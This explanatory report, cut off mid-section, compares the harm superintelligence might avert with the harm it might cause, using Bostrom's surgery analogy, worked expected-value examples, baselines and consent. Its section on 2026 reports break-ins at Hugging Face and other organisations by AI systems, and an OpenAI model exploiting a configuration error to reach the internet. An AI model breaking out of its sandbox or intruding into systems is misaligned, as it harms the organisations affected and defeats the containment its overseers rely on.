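# Does superintelligence prevent more harm than it causes? How to make and judge the comparison

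## What is being compared

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outdo the best chemists, programmers, lawyers and generals at their own work, whereas a chess program excels at only one task. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and whether they should depends in large part on comparing two harms. The first is the suffering and death that people face now from causes a superintelligence might remove, chiefly disease and ageing. The second is the harm it might do that nobody would otherwise suffer, up to the death of everyone.

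In a magazine article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2023) argue that even a "safer" AI means a game of roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) offers a different analogy as a correction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal.

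### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation may kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. The untreated disease stands for the baseline, which is what would happen if nobody built a superintelligence, or nobody built it yet. Bostrom argues that this baseline is not safe. He cites 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other tragedies, and he expects the danger from new technologies other than AI to grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, within a few decades. In his comparison, the patient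 may still put off the operation in the hope of a more skilful surgeon, but he has to take into account the risk of dying while he waits.

The comparison to Russian roulette assumes that not developing superintelligence does no harm, since a player who puts the gun down goes home unharmed. Hunt and Yampolskiy do not deny that people die of cancer, but their argument leaves those deaths out, and they write that "there's no hurry" to develop superintelligence. Their argument that it is dangerous rests on a claim about control, that nobody can reliably explain, predict or verify what a self-improving system will do.

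Their baseline can also include future progress from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Yampolskiy urged a turn to narrow AI in an April 2026 interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. If narrow systems would cure half of all cancers without superintelligence, those cures belong in the baseline and should not be counted as a benefit of superintelligence.

A rough check suggests that the dispute is about more than the odds. Bostrom's opponents compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with a bullet in "almost every chamber". If that means five chambers out of six, the chance of death is about 83 per cent. Bostrom's simplest calculation favours building whenever the chance of immediate universal death is below about 97 per cent, so it would still favour building if he accepted his opponents' odds.

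The disagreement is also partly about whose losses count. Bostrom counts only people alive today, all of whom will die. Humanity as a whole is not dying in this way, and Hunt and Yampolskiy, following the philosopher Toby Ord, want to count a future that could last billions of years. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's restriction to the living and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery makes that omission conspicuous, because a surgeon asks the patient first, whereas here a few companies would be operating on everyone. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

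Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The roulette image also treats the chance as fixed, and the surgical image can too. That much of his argument seems right, and it means that the harm prevented and the harm caused have to be compared separately for each way of building AI.

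Amodei's further claim, that the right choices can make the risks "very small", is far more contested. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement to allow it.

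### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether a superintelligence can prevent most harm, including harm from its own existence. If it cannot, a second question is whether it prevents more harm than it causes. People often argue about the first question and draw conclusions about the second.

Averted harm and caused harm are both measured against the baseline. Averted harm is harm that would have happened without the superintelligence but does not happen with it, such as a death from malaria that only its new vaccine prevents. Caused harm is harm that happens with the superintelligence but would not have happened without it, such as a death in an explosion at a plant that only it could have designed.

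On a hypothetical island of 10,000 people, 1,000 will die over the next ten years if nobody builds anything. The islanders can choose between two systems, and we assume for now that they know exactly what each would do.

| Deaths over ten years | Modest system | Powerful system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the baseline | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Baseline deaths that the system averts | 300 | 900 |
| New deaths that its existence threatens | 50 | 5,000 |
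| New deaths that it heads off in time | 0 | 3,900 |
| New deaths that it causes | 50 | 1,100 |
| Total deaths with the system | 750 | 1,200 |

The modest system does badly on the first question. It prevents 300 of the 1,050 deaths the islanders face, and none of the 50 it causes. Other things equal, the islanders should still want it, because it prevents 250 more deaths than it causes.

The answers are reversed for the powerful system. It prevents 4,800 of 6,000 prospective deaths, including most of those that its own existence would cause, yet 200 more people die than if the islanders had left it alone. The 3,900 prevented deaths that the system would itself have caused do not count as averted harm, because without it nobody would have been in danger of them.

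In this report, a control limit is a bound on how far anyone, including the system itself, can predict, detect or correct the system's effects. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that such limits exist, a superintelligence will do some harm that nobody can prevent. To show that building it would be a mistake, they must also show that this harm is large, or likely enough to be large, compared with the harm the system prevents. A system could also be very good at preventing harm and still leave the world worse off, as the powerful system does on the island.

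### Adding up uncertain outcomes

The islanders' comparison was easier because they knew what would happen. With superintelligence, we have to work with probabilities. The usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning 50 dollars has an expected value of 50 cents.

Suppose the islanders are offered a third system, which can turn out in three ways. They measure value in lives saved over ten years, relative to the baseline, and for simplicity they ignore births.

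- With probability 0.90 the system averts 800 deaths and causes none, for a value of +800.
- With probability 0.09 it averts 300 deaths and causes 500, for a value of −200.
- With probability 0.01 it kills everyone. The value is −9,000 rather than −10,000, because 1,000 of the islanders would have died within the ten years anyway.

The expected value of building is therefore

0.90 × 800 + 0.09 × (−200) + 0.01 × (−9,000) = 720 − 18 − 90 = +612.

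On this reckoning the islanders should build. Now shift nine percentage points from the best outcome to the worst, so that the chance of everyone dying is 10 per cent:

0.81 × 800 + 0.09 × (−200) + 0.10 × (−9,000) = 648 − 18 − 900 = −270.

The system still turns out well about four times in five, but the verdict is reversed because of the tail, the rare, extreme outcomes at either end of a probability distribution. (A once-in-a-thousand-years flood lies in the tail of the distribution of river levels.) The tail subtracts 90 from a total in the hundreds in the first sum, but outweighs everything else combined in the second.

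For the world as a whole, the bad tail includes existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, but a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not, provided the survivors could rebuild. The figure of −9,000 covers only the islanders. If they also count the descendants they would have had, and put the whole loss at 80,000 lives, even the original 1 per cent makes the sum negative (720 − 18 − 800 = −98).

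Counting deaths is a crude way to measure harm because it gives a death at 5 the same weight as a death at 85. Health economists prefer the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by its quality, so four years at half of full quality make two QALYs. With QALYs, an assessor can count pain, disability and death in the same total, but someone has to choose the weights.

The last term, the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Bostrom assumes that people today have a constant hazard of death of 1/40 a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. He supposes that the hazard would fall to 1/1,400 a year after a successful superintelligence, close to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At a constant hazard *h*, the chance of surviving *t* more years is e^(−*ht*), so at 1/40 about 37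 per cent of people live at least another 40 years.

In both the surgery and Russian roulette analogies, going ahead means taking a single large risk. The difference is that the patient faces a hazard for as long as he waits, while the roulette player faces none if he declines.

Assuming a constant hazard of death is a simplification that can mislead. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of a world population of some 8 billion. A constant hazard of 1/40 implies that 2.5 per cent die each year. It gives the right average remaining lifespan but places the deaths too early, because real mortality starts low in a fairly young population and rises as people age. The assumption therefore overstates the harm of a short wait.

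### Why the question became practical in 2026

This comparison was long a matter mainly for philosophers and forecasters, but in 2026 AI developers began to slow down or hold back their own systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists, among other incidents, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's system, which OpenAI announced in July, and break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the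 long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic has also held back the general release of some advanced models and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Still, Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI considers it imperative to go on building smarter AI. The Chinese edition of UA.News notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees even with the call for a slower pace.

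The two images lead to different judgments of Anthropic's six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7 million people die in six weeks. For someone who accepts the surgical image, that is the most lives that could be lost by waiting, and only if superintelligence arrived a full six weeks later and would have ended all death on arrival. Neither is likely, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, its competitors have their own schedules, and new treatments take time to reach patients. For someone who accepts the roulette image, the delay does no harm and may add some safety.

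To compare the harm a superintelligence could prevent with the harm it would cause, an assessor first sets the baseline and decides whose losses count. She then estimates both harms and separately bounds the chance of a rare catastrophe. From these figures she can calculate the highest risk worth accepting and whether waiting would do more good than harm. Finally, she checks whether one rare outcome accounts for most of the total and chooses a rule for handling it.

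## Fixing the baseline and deciding whose losses count

A company that decides not to build superintelligence now might build it ten years later, a rival might build it instead, or everyone might use only narrower AI. Whether superintelligence prevents more harm than it causes can depend on which of these futures it is compared with, so an assessor has to say which one she is using before counting harms.

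### One system, five baselines

Suppose a workshop on the island of 10,000 people can build a powerful system today. If it does, 600 islanders will die over the next twenty years from the old causes, mostly disease, and 800 will die in accidents the system causes, for a total of 1,400. The table compares that total with five invented accounts of what would happen if the workshop did not build the system now.

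| If the workshop does not build now | Deaths over twenty years | Building now means |
|---|---|---|
| The world stays as it is today, with 100 deaths a year | 2,000 | 600 fewer deaths |
| Nobody ever builds the system, but ordinary medicine improves | 1,800 | 400 fewer deaths |
| A rival builds it at once, with worse safeguards | 1,600 | 200 fewer deaths |
| The islanders build only narrower AI | 1,300 | 100 more deaths |
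| The workshop builds it ten years later, after making it safe | 1,200 | 200 more deaths |

Today's world is the easiest baseline to fill in, because death statistics already exist, but the hardest to defend, because no choice open to the islanders would keep the world as it is. This baseline overstates the system's benefit if medicine would have improved anyway, and understates it if new dangers were on the way. Bostrom thinks a sharp change in death rates just before superintelligence would more likely be an increase, but he considers both a doubling and a fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds.

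Never building superintelligence is the right baseline for judging a permanent ban, and Bostrom uses it in his simplest calculation. But few people want a permanent ban. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A comparison with that baseline proves little against people who hold this view, because their proposal is closer to the last two rows of the table.

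Of the possible baselines, narrower AI could weaken the case for speed the most. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments, whether from weaker AI or ordinary medicine, could make the best launch date considerably later. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years, with no greater risk of dying than they would face by waiting less than ten years now. He doubts that such treatments will come quickly, since new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But he never estimates their probability, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this baseline.

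It is also easy to measure the two harms against different baselines without noticing. An enthusiast might say that the system cuts deaths from the old causes from 2,000 to 600, using today's world as the baseline. He might then say that it causes no extra accidents because the rival's system would have caused 1,000 of them, which makes the rival's system the baseline. Together, these claims seem to show 1,400 lives saved, but against any single baseline in the table the system saves at most 600.

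### The trouble with a second thief

Philosophers call this way of measuring harm the counterfactual comparative account. Under it, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by comparing how well off a person is with how well off she would have been under some default action, such as giving her no treatment. The expected shortfall is the harm, and the expected gain is the benefit. Benefit minus harm then equals the action's expected value minus the default's.

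Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who catch it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive. But out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and harms no one. Treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have recovered, since half of the 20 it kills would have lived without it.

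The two treatments have the same net figure, so Richens and colleagues allow a decision-maker to subtract an extra penalty for harm. If she counts caused deaths double, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and treatment 1 still scores 0.8. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill than to fail to save can apply the same penalty to the harm superintelligence causes. She then needs separate totals for averted and caused harm, not just the difference between them.

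The counterfactual account gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have done the same damage (preemption). For example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so by the simple test Alice did him no harm, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues propose holding Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which means she steals nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him directly.

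Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the same verdict through a general theory of causation. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. If they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. For an event to count as harm, they also require the outcome to fall below a default level of well-being. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can normally expect one, but not a waiter in a country where tips are unusual, even though both miss out on the same money.

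Both papers leave the choice of default action to whoever applies the definition, and that choice affects whether a government that delays superintelligence harms the people who die waiting for it. The government harms them if the default is to launch, but only fails to benefit them if the default is not to launch. For Beckers and colleagues, whether it harms them depends on what the sick can reasonably expect, and it is hard to see how anyone could already be entitled to a cure from a machine that does not exist. The deaths belong in the sum either way, and whether they count as harm caused by the government matters only to someone who gives caused harm extra weight.

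The choice of default can also hide harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the normal medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did so and therefore caused no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues would choose "no treatment" as the default in such a case. Similarly, if an AI company took normal industry practice as its default, following that practice would count as harmless, however dangerous it was.

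### "A rival would have built it anyway"

A developer that offers this defence casts itself as Alice and its rival as Eve. It usually adds that the rival would have been less careful, which makes its defence stronger than Alice's. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, who would have been hurt far worse if it had carried on. They conclude that the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because the alternative would have been worse, and that the manufacturer could argue that the harm was justified.

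Bob disagrees because he thinks the car had a third option. It could have alerted him, and he believes he would then have steered clear. If he is right, the harm was strict. The definition cannot settle whether he is right, but it makes clear that the dispute is over what else the car could have done. For the AI developer, the question is whether "we build it or they do" covers every option. If the company could have sought a joint halt with its rivals, or backed a law that bound them all, it has to show that these would have failed.

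Two cases from Richens and colleagues make the defence look more doubtful. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would blame Alice for the theft and excuse the shooting. The paper explains this by saying that people judge the theft by its direct harm and the shooting by its total harm, taking into account what Alice prevented. Alice shoots Bob in order to stop Eve, whereas her theft just happens to come before Eve's. One test of which case an AI company resembles is whether it would still build superintelligence if it had no rivals.

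Total harm seems the right measure for a company deciding what to do, and the defence can succeed on that measure. On the island, the workshop's system leads to 200 fewer deaths than the rival's would. But people who ask whether the workshop is responsible for the 800 accident deaths are asking about direct harm, and the workshop still caused those deaths, whatever the rival planned to do.

Even as a claim about total harm, the defence depends on how likely the rival is to build. Eve is certain to strike in the philosophers' story, but a rival may run out of money, fail or change its mind. Suppose the workshop holds back, and there is then a 60 per cent chance that the rival builds (1,600 deaths) and a 40 per cent chance that the islanders build only narrower AI (1,300 deaths). The expected toll is 1,480, so building now, at 1,400, still saves 80 lives. If the rival's chance of building is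 30 per cent, the expected toll of holding back is 1,390, and building now leads to 10 more deaths. With these death tolls, the defence works only if the rival's chance of building is above one in three.

That chance also depends on what the workshop does. Eve steals only if Alice does not, but in a race one company may build because the other is building. If each workshop believes the other is the careless one, each can truthfully say that building is safer, given what the other plans. Together they then give up the future in which both stay with narrower AI and 1,300 people die. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the expected risk from competitors' systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects recklessness from the others.

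AI companies already make this kind of comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines, and that total risk may rise unnoticed if the baselines shift. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that risk could grow exponentially if each new model only has to be similar to existing ones. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twenty-fifth could be more than ten times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

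The defence is strongest when the dangerous capability is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and modify, treats the added risk as minimal if a model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, though it warns that further training by users may weaken a model's safeguards. Superintelligence is not yet available anywhere, so a developer who uses this defence is relying on a forecast.

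*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past events to estimate the risk without language models, then works out how much the models add. The method needs adjusting for loss of control, because there is no existing rate of AI takeovers to use as a baseline. Nobody can lose control of a superintelligence that was never built, so compared with not building one, the entire risk counts as caused harm.

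### Present people and possible people

Two assessors who use the same baseline can still disagree because they count different people. On a person-affecting view, only the gains and losses of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose, count. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may never exist count as well. If everyone dies next year, the person-affecting loss is about 8 billion lives cut short, while the impersonal loss also includes every later generation.

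Bostrom counts only existing people in his 2026 paper, but he took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He now summarises the 2003 result as that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a billion equally good years ahead of it. Lowering the risk of losing them by one percentage point is then worth ten million years on average. Any shorter delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by that one point and its only harm was using up some of the billion years.

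Bostrom went further in a 2013 paper quoted by Häggström. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That claim requires the future to contain at least 10^16 lives. The 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number, and many people will find it hard to accept a morality in which everyone they know counts for so little. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking the claim literally as a guide to policy. He now says the same of the 2026 paper, more forcefully, although he thinks it errs in the opposite direction.

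A future with far fewer people is still enough to change the verdict. Suppose that launching now carries an 11 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would reduce this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all death at once, an assumption that favours launching early. If we launch now, the expected number of survivors is 7.12 billion of today's 8 billion people. If we wait, about 620 million die in the meantime, and a 90 per cent chance of survival for the rest gives 6.64 billion expected survivors. Counting only people alive today, launching now is better by about 480 million lives. But the extra percentage point of safety also protects future generations. If the future would hold more than about 48 billion lives, roughly six times the present population, waiting saves more lives in expectation.

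Whether we can expect 48 billion future lives depends on how safe the later centuries are. Suppose 10 billion people are born each century. If the chance of extinction is one in ten in every century, humanity can expect to last about ten more, which means 100 billion lives and a case for waiting. If the chance is one in four, the figure is only 40 billion and the case fails. Astronomical figures therefore require a long run of fairly safe centuries as well as a large universe, and anyone who expects them but believes the present is dangerous has to explain why the danger will pass. One possible explanation is superintelligence itself, which Bostrom thinks could reduce other threats to humanity's survival.

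The person-affecting view has its own awkward consequence. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A 30 per cent chance that everyone dies would then be exactly as bad as the certain death of 30 per cent of people. Most of us would think it monstrous to accept those certain deaths in exchange for longer lives. The gamble is worse still if future generations matter at all, because it may leave nobody, while the certain deaths would leave billions of survivors who can have children.

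When readers raised this, Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing a random share of humanity from letting technology go ahead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal. These points are fair, but they rest on moral considerations that his calculation leaves out.

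He has also said that he neither considers the person-affecting stance correct nor endorses it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a parliament, and so worth studying by itself. That approach is reasonable, but it means that no result from the paper can settle whether to build superintelligence, because the paper leaves out the other components of that view.

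### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Some people alive today have far more to gain from an early launch than others. Take a sick 85-year-old whose hazard of death is 1/10 a year and a healthy 20-year-old whose hazard is 1/1,400. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch is 20 per cent now and will be 5 per cent in ten years. Both people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch today. If the launch is delayed ten years, the 20-year-old's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 94 per cent, while the 85-year-old's is 35 per cent, because she will probably die before the launch.

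An assessor could count everyone's gains and losses equally or give extra weight to those who are worse off, an approach known as prioritarianism. Bostrom points out that many public policy analyses do the latter, and he argues that this favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. He also notes that remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, although the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap.

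It is debatable whether the old are worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He says it seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old merely because she has lived less.

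A more serious rival is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. Anyone who holds this view should want superintelligence launched much later, because long lives would add less value, and the young would be risking years that the old have already had. Bostrom thinks the view's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

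The study supports his point that old people value more life, but it counts against the claim that the sick have less to lose. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for perfect health values her present life at eleven-twelfths of full quality or better. For patients like these, the case for speed depends mainly on how little time they have left and only slightly on their poor health.

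The priority argument also assumes that the worse off will receive the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. If rejuvenation reached poor countries fifteen years after rich ones, the world's poor would face the full risk on launch day, and many would die before the treatment arrived. For them, a later launch with a plan for sharing the treatment could be better than an early launch without one.

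### What people want, and whether anyone has asked them

Häggström objects that people care about more than their own life-years. He is an existing person who cares about future generations, so a calculation that leaves this preference out does not represent him. Even someone who holds that only the living count can conclude that human extinction would be terrible, because so many of the living badly want humanity to continue.

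Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people already alive. An old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he may prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects such wishes roughly to cancel out. But the wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it. Replying to critics, he agreed that people have such preferences and said that these belong in a separate, impersonal analysis. He also argued that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far less on preventing climate change than on amenities for the present population. That is probably right, but his models give future generations no weight at all, and a government can care less about its citizens' descendants than about its citizens and still care whether those descendants exist.

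Häggström predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find it outrageous to be asked. His prediction is not based on a survey. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not reflect their interests, because they can misjudge how risky AI is or how good life after it would be. Häggström replies that overriding people's answers on those grounds is paternalism, which he rejects when everyone's life may be at stake.

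*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. It concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody will always refuse.

A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but individuals could not refuse the risk for themselves the way a surgical patient can. The majority would accept it on behalf of the minority, children and people not yet born. The conflict between the 85-year-old and the 20-year-old would also remain, and the result would depend on how many voters of each kind there were.

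Supporters of building superintelligence quickly can reply that the dying have not consented to a delay either. Whether this objection is as strong as the one against building depends on the default. If the default is that nobody may expose others to a new danger without permission, the builders need consent and those who want to wait do not. If neither building nor waiting is the default, both sides impose something on people who never agreed to it, and a vote is one way to choose.

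## Estimating the harm it could prevent

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is close to the official count. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives 61 million deaths for 2023, or about 167,000 a day. The Global Burden of Disease study, which separately estimates deaths by cause in every country, puts the 2023 total at 60.1 million, including 4.67 million children under five, according to Medical Dialogues.

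Only some of these deaths should count as averted harm. A far more intelligent researcher might have saved people who died of diseases that nobody knows how to cure. But a new discovery would have done less for people who died because a decades-old treatment never reached them.

### What people die of, and what stands in the way

Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes 32 per cent of deaths in 2023 to heart diseases (including strokes), 18 per cent to cancers and about 14 per cent to infections. The table lists some of the main causes and obstacles to preventing them. The choice of obstacles is a rough judgement, and most causes have more than one obstacle.

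| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases and strokes | 19 million | Ageing arteries, cheap drugs that patients never get, tobacco and diet |
| Cancers | 11 million | Missing knowledge, slow trials, tobacco |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | Tobacco, air pollution, no way to restore damaged lungs |
| Dementias | 2.1 million | Missing knowledge |
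| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.1 million | Poverty, poor delivery |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 million | Poverty, poor delivery |
| Suicide | 0.8 million | Despair, poorly understood illness |
| Malaria | 0.7 million | Poverty, poor delivery |

The figures for lung disease and dementia come from WHO, and those for diarrhoea, tuberculosis and malaria come from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025). The others come from multiplying 60 million deaths by Our World in Data's percentages. Some of these figures are much less certain than they look, because many poor countries register few deaths. The range for malaria is about 260,000 to 1.26 million deaths.

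Superintelligence would help most directly where knowledge is missing, as with dementia. Doctors already know how to prevent or treat tuberculosis, malaria, diarrhoeal diseases and HIV, yet together these killed about 3.6 million people in 2023. A superintelligence might still reduce these deaths by making treatments cheaper or poor countries richer, but that depends on who controls it and how they share the gains.

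Heart disease falls in between. According to WHO, deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, fell by 18 per cent in high-income countries between 2000 and 2023, even though their populations aged. In lower-middle-income countries they roughly doubled. Population growth and ageing explain some of the difference, but the fall in rich countries suggests that existing medicine could prevent many of these deaths elsewhere.

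People's choices also affect how much harm could be prevented. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* covers risks that people or governments could change, and Medical Dialogues reports that such risks contribute to nearly half of all death and disability. Some of them, such as dirty air, are not a matter of personal choice. Medicine can also make harmful choices easier to avoid, as drugs that suppress appetite have done for obesity. War is harder to address this way, because the people fighting may not want it to stop.

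Diseases of old age would matter less if we counted years of life lost instead of deaths. In 2023, the average age at death in sub-Saharan Africa was 38 for women and 36 for men, compared with 81 for women and 75 for men in high-income countries. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* finds that disorders of newborn babies account for more lost years of life than any other cause. Even if intelligence alone could produce a cure for dementia, the cure might add fewer years of life per patient than a clean delivery room does.

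Many of these kinds of death would become rarer even without superintelligence. Deaths from diarrhoeal diseases fell from 2.3 million in 2000 to 1.1 million in 2023. *Global Health 2050*, a *Lancet* commission report cited in the same paper, concluded that targeted investment could cut the chance of dying before 70 by up to half by mid-century. Any of that improvement that would happen anyway belongs in the baseline.

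### The case for a compressed century

The best-known case for large and rapid benefits is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a data centre full of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse data. His main prediction, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that such systems would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expects advances that include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

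Amodei argues that a few discoveries, such as new ways to read or edit genes, account for much of the progress in biology, and that a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. He infers that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of skilled researchers would produce many more such discoveries. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of notes on the essay, calls this argument "powerfully compelling". But researchers may also succeed repeatedly because one breakthrough brings them more money, better students and better equipment for the next. If that explains much of the pattern, extra intelligence alone would achieve less than Amodei expects.

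Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", because physical experiments take time.

Bostrom assumes more than Amodei predicts. In Bostrom's models, superintelligence cures all diseases and develops therapies that restore the old to youthful health. The second assumption matters much more than the first, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. In France in 1999, for example, people aged 60 to 64 died of respiratory diseases at almost 440 times the rate of people aged 20 to 24, according to Our World in Data.

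As a rule of thumb, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years in most populations. If cancer causes 18 per cent of deaths at every age, a complete cure would lower everyone's risk by 18 per cent, to that of someone about 2.3 years younger. Heart disease and cancer together cause about half of all deaths, so curing both would halve the risk. That would add only about eight years to an adult's life, because people who avoid a fatal heart attack at 75 still face a rising risk of death from other causes.

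If a treatment instead kept everyone's risk at a healthy 20-year-old's level, as Bostrom assumes, people would live about 1,400 years on average. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, in case ageing itself remains unsolved. By the same rule of thumb, even that gain would require cutting the risk of death at every age by about 82 per cent.

So the largest benefits depend on curing ageing, which Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, is possible. He cites earlier works in support, including Amodei's essay, so the two men's expectations are not independent evidence. Nothing known about biology rules out a cure for ageing, but nobody has made an old person young again. An assessor should therefore estimate the probability of a cure and report her total with and without it.

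### Why cures might come slowly

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that automating most of a process may speed it up much less than one would expect. If the remaining steps are essential and hard to improve, they limit how fast the whole process can go.

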